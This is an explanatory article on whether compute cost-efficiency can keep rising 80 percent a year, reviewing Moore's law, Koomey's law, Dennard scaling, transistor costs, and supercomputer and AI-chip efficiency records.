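# Can compute cost-efficiency gains of 80 percent a year be sustained? Moore's law, Koomey's law and the wider record

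## What an 80 percent yearly gain means

Compute cost-efficiency is the amount of useful computing that a dollar buys, counting every cost of providing it, including chips, buildings, electricity and staff. It has risen for as long as electronic computers have existed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. Discussions of the subject usually mention two trends. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, describes the growth in the number of transistors (the microscopic switches that do a chip's work) on each chip. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the growth in the number of computations that a unit of electricity can power.

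AI forecasts rely on these trends because training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. The essay looks back at the best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how many FLOP a human-level system would need and how fast the industry's supply of FLOP was growing, then calculated when supply would meet that need. Supply grows when companies spend more and when each dollar buys more. A figure such as 80 percent a year is the growth in what each dollar buys, and a twenty-year forecast compounds it twenty times.

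### Two readings of the same number

An 80 percent yearly gain in cost-efficiency means that a dollar buys 80 percent more computing each year. If a dollar buys 100 units this year, it buys 180 next year. Each unit then costs 1/1.8, or about 56 percent, of what it did, so the cost per unit has fallen by 44 percent, not 80 percent. At that pace, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.18 years and grows 357-fold in ten years.

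If the cost per unit falls 80 percent in a year, a dollar that bought 100 units now buys 500. At that rate, the number of units a dollar buys grows 400 percent a year, doubles roughly every five months, and is almost ten million times larger after ten years.

Both usages appear in company news. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that a new AI chip, the TPU 8i, has 80 percent better performance per dollar than the previous generation, or 1.8 times as much, so businesses can serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, so a customer's dollar buys five times as much.

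Neither figure is a yearly rate. Google's compares one chip generation with the next, so the gain is 80 percent a year if generations arrive a year apart, but 34 percent a year if they arrive two years apart (the square root of 1.8 is about 1.34). The gain also depends on the job. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google's claim that a sister chip, the TPU 8t, delivers up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of the same predecessor in large-scale training. OpenAI's figure is a selling price, which a company can cut even if its own costs don't fall. An analyst in Fortune's report attributed the general decline in AI prices to labs having to cut them and to customers switching to cheaper, simpler models, neither of which requires computing itself to have become cheaper.

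From here on, 80 percent a year means growth in output per dollar: a multiplication by 1.8 every year.

### Converting one form of a rate into another

Researchers more often publish a doubling time than a percentage. If a quantity doubles every T years, its growth per year, g, is

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

and the way back is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Over ten years the quantity multiplies by 2^(10/T), which is the same as (1 + g)^10. The cost of one unit falls each year by g/(1 + g).

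A quantity that doubles every two years grows 41 percent a year, because the square root of 2 is 1.414. Dividing the 100 percent gain by two gives 50 percent a year, which is too high because it ignores compounding. At 50 percent a year, the quantity would rise 58-fold in ten years, rather than the 32-fold that comes from doubling every two years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Yearly fall in cost per unit | Multiple after ten years |
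|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 31% | 23% | 14 |
| 2 years | 41% | 29% | 32 |
| 1.57 years | 56% | 36% | 83 |
| 1.18 years | 80% | 44% | 357 |

The two-year row is the pace Moore gave in 1975 for the number of components on a chip. The 1.57-year row comes from *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, in which Koomey, Berard and colleagues fitted it to computations per kilowatt-hour between 1946 and 2009. Raising the yearly gain from 56 to 80 percent makes the ten-year multiple more than four times as large. A quantity that doubles every two years needs seventeen years to grow 357-fold, compared with ten years at 80 percent a year.

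Growth rates are also reported in other units. The research group Epoch AI gives the same trend as 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A gain of 80 percent a year is 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain in a little under four years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) counts doublings per year, so a 16-month doubling time becomes 0.75. On that measure, 80 percent a year is 0.85. Forecasters often use yearly multiples, in which 1.4 means growth of 40 percent and 4 means growth of 300 percent.

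Falls in cost need the most care, because sources report them over different periods. Gartner (2026), the market research firm, predicts that running an AI model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90 percent fall over five years works out to 37 percent a year, or 58 percent more output per dollar each year, which is slower than an 80 percent yearly gain. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports a fall of about 47 percent per quarter, which compounds to a factor of 13 in a year, a much faster gain. That figure is for the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, so it reflects better software as well as cheaper computing.

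The 80 percent rate is a figure to be tested, not a named forecaster's prediction, and published figures lie on both sides of it. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that the total cost of owning computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or about 35 percent more compute per dollar each year. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, gives a much higher rate. It extends a curve from the futurist Ray Kurzweil on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and fits a formula to a long historical plot to get a present doubling time of about 0.93 years, or 111 percent a year. Its author acknowledges that recent studies find doubling times of more than two years.

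### Four things that people measure

A growth rate also has to refer to a specific quantity. Four are in common use, and they are easy to confuse because they rose together for decades.

The oldest measure is the number of transistors per chip. Moore's original observation, in 1965, was about the number of components on the chip that was cheapest to make per component, not about speed. Koomey and colleagues point out that the popular version of Moore's law, "computing performance doubles every 18 months," fits the history of personal computers well, but Moore never said it. According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, later writers have stretched the idea to almost every performance measure of computer hardware. Koomey (2010), in the lecture slides *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, used not-equal signs to distinguish performance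 with real software, performance on benchmarks (standard test programs), and transistor counts.

Computations per unit of energy are closer to a measure of cost, though electricity is only part of the cost of computing. Koomey and colleagues divide the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour. Many computers spend little time at full load, however. According to the article, servers in ordinary business use approach it only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Power supplies, disk drives and network cards also use electricity, and their efficiency need not improve at the same rate.

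Peak performance per dollar of chip takes price into account. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a simple version of this measure for its starting value. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second and costs around $40,000. Multiplying the speed by the 31.5 million seconds in a year and dividing by the price gives roughly 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. This assumes the chip runs at full speed all year and leaves out the cost of everything around it.

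Epoch AI's version is more elaborate but has the same limits. Its prices cover the chip's card or module, not the server, and its speeds come from specification sheets. Epoch AI warns that actual performance per dollar can differ substantially with the software, the memory, the network and the kind of model. To help make figures comparable, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, since a chip can otherwise seem to double its speed just by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. It also corrects for inflation, which raises the yearly gain from 45 percent to 49 percent on the same data.

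Gains in speed alone can look much larger than gains in cost-efficiency. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 with the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The newer chip does roughly 200 times the work at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, so it is some 37 times as cost-effective. Over about nine years, that is a gain of 80 percent a year in performance but 49 percent a year in cost-efficiency. Someone who saw only the performance figures could wrongly conclude that 80 percent a year was the usual rate. So-called Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, can mislead in the same way. A table of trends from Epoch AI gives it a doubling time of 1.08 years, or 90 percent a year, but it measures FLOP per second without accounting for price.

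The measure that matters for an AI budget is useful work per dollar of total cost. Useful work is computing that advances the job, rather than the peak on the specification sheet. Total cost is all spending over a system's life on chips, memory, networking, buildings, power, cooling and staff. Few published series measure this, and some include only part of the total cost. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts ordinary processors and network switches as well as AI chips, but leaves out power generation and data centre construction.

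The growth rate depends on the measure, even for the same hardware. For the graphics processors that AI developers use, an older study from Epoch AI found that speed doubled every 2.3 years, speed per dollar every 2.1 years and speed per watt every 3.0 years. Those are growth rates of 35, 39 and 26 percent a year, which would multiply the three measures by 20, 27 and 10 over a decade.

### From the chip to the bill

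An example with invented numbers shows how a gain in transistors can shrink before it reaches the buyer. Over its life, one chip in a data centre costs its owner $60,000: $30,000 for the chip, $6,000 for electricity and $24,000 for its share of everything else. A new model has 80 percent more transistors, but the designers use some of them for on-chip memory, so peak speed rises only 60 percent. The new chip costs 20 percent more and draws 30 percent more power. Memory outside the chip has not sped up as much, so the chip spends part of its time waiting for data and runs the owner's real work only 40 percent faster.

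| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.8 | 80% |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1.6 / 1.3 | 23% |
| Peak performance per dollar of chip | 1.6 / 1.2 | 33% |
| Useful work per dollar of total cost | 1.4 / 1.13 | 24% |

The 1.13 in the last row is the new lifetime cost, $67,800, divided by the old one. The better chip did not reduce the cost of the building, the network or the staff, and the chip itself cost more. If the owner gained 24 percent every year, they would get about 8.5 times as much useful computing per dollar after ten years, compared with 357 times as many transistors.

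Useful work per dollar can also grow faster than the hardware improves. The owner of a server that is busy 10 percent of the time can raise that to 20 percent and get nearly twice the work for the same money, without buying new hardware. Many real savings come from better scheduling, better software and fewer idle machines. But a server can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, so one that starts at 10 percent can gain at most a factor of ten, which growth of 80 percent a year would use up in under four years.

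## Transistors per chip: Moore's law, 1965 to 2025

Moore, who then ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published his original observation in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), an article in *Electronics*. He found that the number of components per chip (transistors, resistors and the like) that minimized the cost of each component was doubling roughly every year.

The silicon and packaging for a very small circuit cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten, so doubling the count nearly halves the cost per component. Circuits with too many components fail too often, because one flaw can ruin a chip and a larger circuit is more likely to contain one. The manufacturer then has to recover the cost of the scrapped chips from the working ones.

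An example with invented numbers shows how the cost per component depends on the size of the circuit. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make and package, and the share of chips that work is e^(−n/50) for a circuit of n components. With 10 components, 82 percent of chips work and each working component costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 37 percent of chips work, but the cost per working component falls to 54 cents. With 150, 5 percent work and the cost rises to $1.34. If engineers then halve the rate of defects per component, the cheapest size moves from 50 components to 100, where each working component costs 27 cents.

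In 1965, Moore wrote that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. His *1995 SPIE Speech* put the number for 1962 at about ten. In 1965 he expected the number to keep doubling every year for at least another ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origins of the law.

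Moore's article also forecast that by 1970 the circuits with the lowest cost per component would hold about 1,000 components, 20 times as many as in 1965, and that each component would cost a tenth as much. Over those five years, the component count would grow 82 percent a year, doubling every 1.16 years, while the number of components a dollar buys would grow 58 percent a year, doubling every 1.5 years. The two rates differ because a chip with 20 times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, costs twice as much.

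### The 1975 revision

The yearly doubling held. In a 1975 conference speech, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become larger, and manufacturers were drawing finer lines on them. He attributed the rest, about a factor of 100, to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant putting working components in space that insulation and wiring had taken up.

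| Cause | Factor, 1959 to 1975 | Growth per year | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 21% | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines | 32 | 24% | No change in the trend |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 33% | At most another factor of four |

Cleverer design had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines, but its gains were running out because the densest chip of 1975, a memory chip, already packed its components almost as tightly as the line width allowed. Larger chips and finer lines alone would give growth of about 50 percent a year. Moore suggested that by the end of the decade the pace might be closer to a doubling every two years, or 41 percent a year. People have used this version of the law since.

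Moore also said in the 1975 speech that the cost of an electronic function had fallen "several thousand-fold" since the first integrated circuits, which is the closest match to an 80 percent yearly gain in the transistor record. If that means 3,000 to 5,000 times over 14 to 16 years, a dollar bought between 65 and 84 percent more each year. On that reading, a rate of about 80 percent lasted for a decade and a half, in an industry that started from a single component and had a lot of wasted space to fill.

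People wrongly credit Moore with predicting a doubling every 18 months, which works out to 59 percent a year. steve.blog's *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024) calls this figure a blend of his yearly and two-yearly predictions. The Wikipedia article *Moore's law* traces it to David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned in 1975 that if transistor counts doubled every two years, chip performance would double about every 18 months with no increase in power. House's version has a physical basis, because smaller transistors also switch faster, and a 12 percent yearly gain in speed raises the 41 percent yearly growth in transistor count to 59 percent. But it describes performance, and it could hold only while chips kept getting faster.

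### Counting transistors up to 2025

The two-year pace lasted half a century, according to one widely used chart. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows the average microprocessor growing from 2,308 transistors in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years, or 41 percent a year. The data come from a collection by the computational scientist Karl Rupp.

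Newer data point to a slowdown. About five years ago Koomey and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began compiling a history of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They built on Rupp's collection and earlier ones, including one from Stanford, and later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT publicly released the resulting Processor Database on 17 November 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It covers CPUs and GPUs, the highly parallel processors that do most AI work, and the team plans to add other kinds of chip.

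Koomey had shown first results at an industry conference a month earlier. *What's next for computing?* (2026) plots the geometric mean of transistors per CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025, with a regression line fitted to the whole period and, for comparison, a line that doubles every two years. The means have fallen below the two-year line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

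A gap on such a graph can look dramatic even when yearly growth rates differ only modestly. For example, a count that doubled every 2.2 years instead of every two would be about a fifth as high after fifty years, yet it would have grown 37 percent a year instead of 41.

The two charts disagree partly because they use different methods. Our World in Data's rate compares only the first and last years, so one unusually large processor at the end can hide a slowdown. Koomey's regression uses every year and includes only CPUs, and it takes a geometric mean for each year, which limits how much a single giant chip can raise that year's figure. Koomey's data also extend four years later. Koomey's method is better for judging whether the typical CPU still keeps Moore's pace.

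For GPUs, the MIT researchers have published trends in speed but not in transistor counts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. The researchers planned to release the data as part of the Processor Database. Peak speed rose 62 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 1.43 years, and 51 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic, doubling every 1.67 years.

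Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPU progress has outpaced Moore's law. This compares speed with transistor counts, and much of the extra speed came from using the transistors differently. Nvidia added units that do only the matrix arithmetic AI needs, and gave less space to the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. The 16-bit figure also includes a one-time gain from switching formats. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those years. The researchers doubt that the rates will last, since several of the improvements are short-term measures that may soon bring diminishing returns.

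### Clock speed, density and chip size

While transistor counts kept climbing, other things that people associate with Moore's law had already stalled.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled first. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit of area, a relationship that engineers later formalised as Dennard scaling. Designers relied on it through the 1980s and 1990s. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates its breakdown to around 2006. According to Shape of Code, a blog on software data, it broke down because engineers had trouble lowering the voltage below about one volt and because the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers began putting more cores, or complete processing units,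 on each chip instead, but extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can split into parallel parts.

Density, the number of transistors on a given area, held up for longer but unevenly. In the early decades, each new manufacturing generation cut the width of the features on a chip by 30 percent, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Since 0.7 times 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor then took up about half the area and density doubled. Logic circuits have continued to shrink in recent generations, with some help from design tricks, but the on-chip memory known as SRAM has lagged since 2018, according to TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* Designers could shorten logic cells by removing some of the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors, but they cannot do the same with memory cells.

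*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, puts SRAM density at the 7-nanometre generation at about a fifth of what ideal shrinking from 65 nanometres would have given, and estimates that the step to 5 nanometres added only about 13 percent. *The Future of Memory* (2025) concludes that manufacturers can no longer shrink SRAM cells at all. An SRAM cell holds its value with a matched pair of tiny circuits, and at nearly atomic dimensions small manufacturing differences spoil the match. Logic tolerates those differences better because each stage of a logic circuit restores the signal. A processor that uses much of its area for memory therefore gains much less from a new generation than one that is mostly logic.

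Transistors per chip can keep rising after density slows if the chips get bigger. The extreme case is the WSE-3 from Cerebras, an American AI chip company, a single processor made from an entire 300-millimetre silicon wafer. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists it at 4 trillion transistors. Among GPUs, AMD held the record for a year with 153 billion until Nvidia passed it in late 2024. But most designers can't keep enlarging a single piece of silicon, because manufacturing equipment can pattern only a limited area at a time. Nvidia's largest chips were already close to that limit.

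Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, Nvidia has joined more than one piece of silicon, or die, in a single package. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a package as one GPU. By that count, transistors per chip can double without any transistor getting smaller, but the manufacturer has to make twice as much silicon.

Building chips this way makes economic sense because smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects. The same reasoning is behind Moore's 1965 cost curve, and Moore wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller, separately packaged functions. Nvidia also designs its dies with spare parts, partly so that it can switch off defective cores and still sell the chip. The full GH100 die has 18,432 cores, but the products Nvidia sells have 16,896 or 14,592 of them working. A raw transistor count therefore includes the transistors in the 8 to 21 percent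 of cores that the buyer cannot use.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

The cost per transistor matters more than the number of transistors per chip for forecasting how much compute a dollar will buy, and people in the industry disagree about that cost.

In the early decades, the doubling of density with each generation cut the cost of a transistor by 20 to 30 percent a year, according to TechInsights, which is equivalent to 25 to 43 percent more transistors per dollar. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued that the decline had ended with the 28-nanometre generation. He has an interest in the claim because his company works on an alternative to shrinking, an objection that doesn't apply to Google in the same way. Google's Milind Shah also said, at a 2023 engineering conference, that cost per transistor stalled at 28 nanometres and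 has stayed flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that on Shah's figures the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that do logic, has risen since 2012, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres.

PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* disputes the claim in its title, citing retail prices. Intel's Core i9-14900K has around 25 billion transistors and sells for about $550. Ten years earlier, Intel's top mainstream desktop chip had a little over two billion and sold for just under $600. A dollar therefore bought about 13 times as many transistors, a gain of 29 percent a year before correcting for inflation. Nvidia's mid-range graphics processors went from 3.5 billion transistors in 2012 to 35 billion, but the price of the cards did not rise tenfold. PC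 Gamer argues that a high-end desktop processor would now cost several thousand dollars if transistors had stopped getting cheaper.

That last step holds only if the silicon accounted for most of the old price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the silicon in a $600 processor cost $30 to make. With twelve times as many transistors at the same cost each, the silicon would cost $360, and the manufacturer could still sell the new chip for $550 at a smaller profit. Retail prices over that decade therefore measure what buyers got for their money, but not whether the silicon itself became cheaper to make. Gains that come from a shrinking profit margin can't continue once the margin is gone.

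PC Gamer suggests that Shah's figures mostly reflect what TSMC charges its customers. TSMC was behind Intel in 2012 but now leads the world and has raised its prices, so its customers could face a flat cost per transistor even if TSMC's own costs had fallen. Intel would be less exposed to those price rises because it makes many of its own processors. For AI, TSMC's prices are more relevant than its costs, since it manufactures Nvidia's chips.

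| Evidence | Period | Growth per year in transistors per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1975 speech, cost per function | about 1960 to 1975 | 65–84% | 1.1–1.4 years |
| TechInsights, cost per transistor | early generations | 25–43% | 1.9–3.1 years |
| PC Gamer, Intel chips at retail | about 2013 to 2023 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Shah, recent generations | 2012 to 2023 | none | none |

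Memory chips give Shah some support. *The Future of Memory* finds that the cost per byte of DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, has been flat for over a decade. DRAM cells are still getting smaller, but the high cost of etching the deep, narrow structures that store the charge cancels out the savings.

Wafer prices support the same conclusion, though the source is weaker. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki, relaying media reports, puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000 or more. At those prices, a 2-nanometre wafer has to carry 50 percent more transistors to keep the cost of each unchanged. Doubling the density, as in the early decades, would still cut the cost per transistor by a quarter, but a 13 percent gain, which *Exstill* estimates for memory at 5 nanometres, would raise it by about a third.

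Manufacturers have kept moving to new generations because customers get other benefits from them. Or-Bach notes that fitting more of a system onto one chip improves speed and efficiency. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to absorb the higher costs, and that AI buyers no longer judge leading-edge chips by cost per transistor.

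At full pace, with transistor counts doubling every two years, Moore's law gives 41 percent a year, about half the 80 percent in question. Even if chip prices did not rise, other improvements would have to add 27 percent a year, compounded, to reach 80 percent. If Shah is right about cost, shrinking transistors no longer puts more of them in a dollar's worth of silicon, and nearly all of the 80 percent has to come from getting more work out of each transistor and from cheaper power, packaging and everything else around the chip.

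## Computations per unit of energy: Koomey's law, 1946 to today

A dollar can buy more computing when each computation needs less electricity, even if it buys no more transistors than before. The record of this efficiency goes back further than that of Moore's law, to ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946.

### Sixty-three years of computers at full load

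For each machine, Koomey and colleagues needed the speed at full load and the power it drew at that speed. They took most of the speeds from the economist William Nordhaus, who had rated more than 200 computers in millions of computations per second. They accepted only measured power, because the figure printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the machine draws. Military surveys from the 1950s and 1960s supplied the measurements for the early machines, and Koomey measured a collector's Altair 8800, Apple II and Osborne 1.

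The regression tables in Koomey's 2009 version of the study cover 76 machines. Computations per kilowatt-hour grew 56 percent a year, doubling every 1.57 years and increasing about a trillionfold over 63 years. The year a machine appeared explains 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its efficiency. The 95 percent confidence interval for the growth rate is 53 to 57 percent a year, which excludes 80 percent.

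The 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because large departures from the trend look small when a quantity rises a trillionfold. A typical machine was about a factor of three off the line. Fits to shorter periods are much worse. From 1946 to 1958, the era of vacuum tubes, efficiency grew 67 percent a year (a doubling every 1.35 years), but with only ten machines the interval runs from 34 to 108 percent. Those years are therefore compatible with growth of either 80 or 40 percent a year. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing tubes, the most efficient computers on sale were about a hundred times as efficient as the least efficient.

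The long-run trend also hid a slowdown after 2000. Koomey explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not originally examined those years separately. When he did, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years, or 31 percent a year. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly.

### Why shrinking transistors stopped saving as much power

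Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described the rule in 1974.

A transistor stores a small electric charge and releases it when it switches. The energy this takes is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Multiplying by the number of switches per second gives the power. Suppose a new generation cuts every dimension by 30 percent. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its old value, both if the voltage also falls 30 percent and if it stays the same.

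| Quantity | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switches per second | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation put about twice as many transistors on a chip of a given size and ran them 43 percent faster, with no increase in heat. If the voltage stops falling, each generation about doubles the heat. A chip that drew 100 watts would draw 3,500 after five generations and produce far more heat than a cooling system could remove from it. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Even at a constant clock speed, power per unit of area rises 43 percent with each generation, so after one generation a chip held to 100 watts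 can switch only about 70 percent of its transistors at once.

Efficiency gains depend on how fast the energy per switch falls. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would rise 71 percent a year under the left-hand column (doubling every 1.3 years) and 20 percent a year under the right-hand column (doubling every 3.9 years). Shrinking alone would therefore have fallen short of 80 percent a year even while Dennard's rule held. The 31 percent a year that Koomey measured after 2000 was higher than 20 percent because engineers also improved designs in other ways.

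Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is switched off. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold can increase leakage up to tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10 percent in chips with 0.1-micrometre features. The voltage decline faded over several chip generations; Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, and other accounts date it to 2005 or 2006.

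Later transistors with upright fins cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but today's chips still run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage low and 0.3 delivers enough current. Lowering the voltage to 0.5 would halve the energy per switch, which is one more doubling of efficiency.

### Idle computers and busy ones

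Most computers do very little most of the time. In a 2016 article for Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an AMD engineer, wrote that such computers run at peak output 1 to 2 percent of the time. They proposed judging them by typical-use efficiency, a computer's maximum speed divided by its average power over a normal pattern of use.

On that measure, AMD's laptops doubled their efficiency every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016, or 50 percent a year. Servers in a standard industry test improved at the same rate from 2009 to 2016 when measured by peak speed divided by the power drawn at 10 percent load. At full load, their efficiency doubled only every 2.9 years, or 27 percent a year.

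A hypothetical laptop shows where the extra gain came from. It draws 30 watts when busy, 2 percent of the time, and 3 watts when idle, so it averages 3.5 watts. Cutting the idle power to 0.3 watts lowers the average to 0.9, a fourfold gain, though the processor computes no more efficiently than before. Eliminating the remaining idle power would gain only another factor of 1.5, because the busy periods contribute 0.6 watts to the average. Koomey and Naffziger expected this limit and predicted that peak power would again dominate laptops' energy use within about a decade.

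AI servers have little to gain from cutting idle power, as laptops do once most of theirs is gone. A server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy, 80 percent of the time, and 3 kilowatts when idle would average 8.6 kilowatts. Removing all its idle power would be a one-time saving of 7 percent. Koomey and Naffziger note that at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose servers are much busier than an ordinary company's, efficiency was improving at about the slower, full-load rate.

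### Scientific supercomputers

Supercomputers also work near full load, and their efficiency is on public record. The TOP500 project ranks the 500 fastest machines twice a year by their speed at solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and its Green500 list reorders them by speed per watt. Koomey reported in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, a gain of 39 percent a year, for both the fastest machine and the whole list.

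The rate was lower over a longer period. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, a gain of 35 percent a year. Their data covered 9,682 machines from thirty TOP500 lists, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024). The best Green500 score rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, about 31 percent a year (*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, 2025).

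The efficiency record rose only 12 percent between 2023 and June 2026, when TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) ranked KAIROS, a small French machine, first at 73.28 gigaflops per watt. The third-place score was 69.1 in the November 2024 list (TOP500, 2024) and 69.43 in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that the ten most efficient machines in November 2026 were the same as in June.

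This standstill is poor evidence that chips have stopped improving. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports TOP500's explanation that AI companies are buying up the memory and processors. KAIROS and the three machines ranked just below it use Nvidia's GH200, which predates the Blackwell generation. The ranking also depends on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI.

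### AI chips

The three-year doubling for AI chips, or 26 percent a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29 percent a year, for GPUs of all kinds. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) follows only the leading chips, includes Google's TPUs, and finds a faster doubling, about every two years in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40 percent a year in 2026. Whole AI supercomputers have improved a little more slowly, by about 34 percent a year.

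Figures for a chip's energy efficiency usually divide its peak speed by its rated power. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) uses this method and reports steady gains over five TPU generations, but acknowledges that Google's own engineers recommend dividing useful work by the power a chip actually draws.

According to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Nvidia's William Dally estimated in a talk that AI hardware became 1,250 times as energy-efficient between 2012 and 2024. That is an average gain of 81 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.17 years.

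Dally credited the gains mainly to shorter numbers, not smaller transistors. Chips went from 32 bits per number to as few as 4. If the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, that switch could account for a factor of up to 64, and everything else improved only 28 percent a year. If energy falls in simple proportion to the number of bits, the switch gave a factor of 8 and the rest improved 52 percent a year. Either way, the total would not have reached 80 percent a year without shorter numbers, and only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar objection to Huang's law, because mixing number formats nearly doubles its apparent rate of progress. Dally said that shorter numbers and more complex instructions were "largely mined out" and that the next gains would come from sparsity, which means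 skipping calculations that hardly affect the answer.

| Record | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at full load | 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.57 years |
| Computers at full load | after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Servers at full load | 2009–2016 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Servers in typical use | 2009–2016 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 35% | 2.29 years |
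| Leading AI chips, 16-bit | to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia AI chips, 32-bit falling to 4-bit | 2012–2024 | 81% | 1.17 years |

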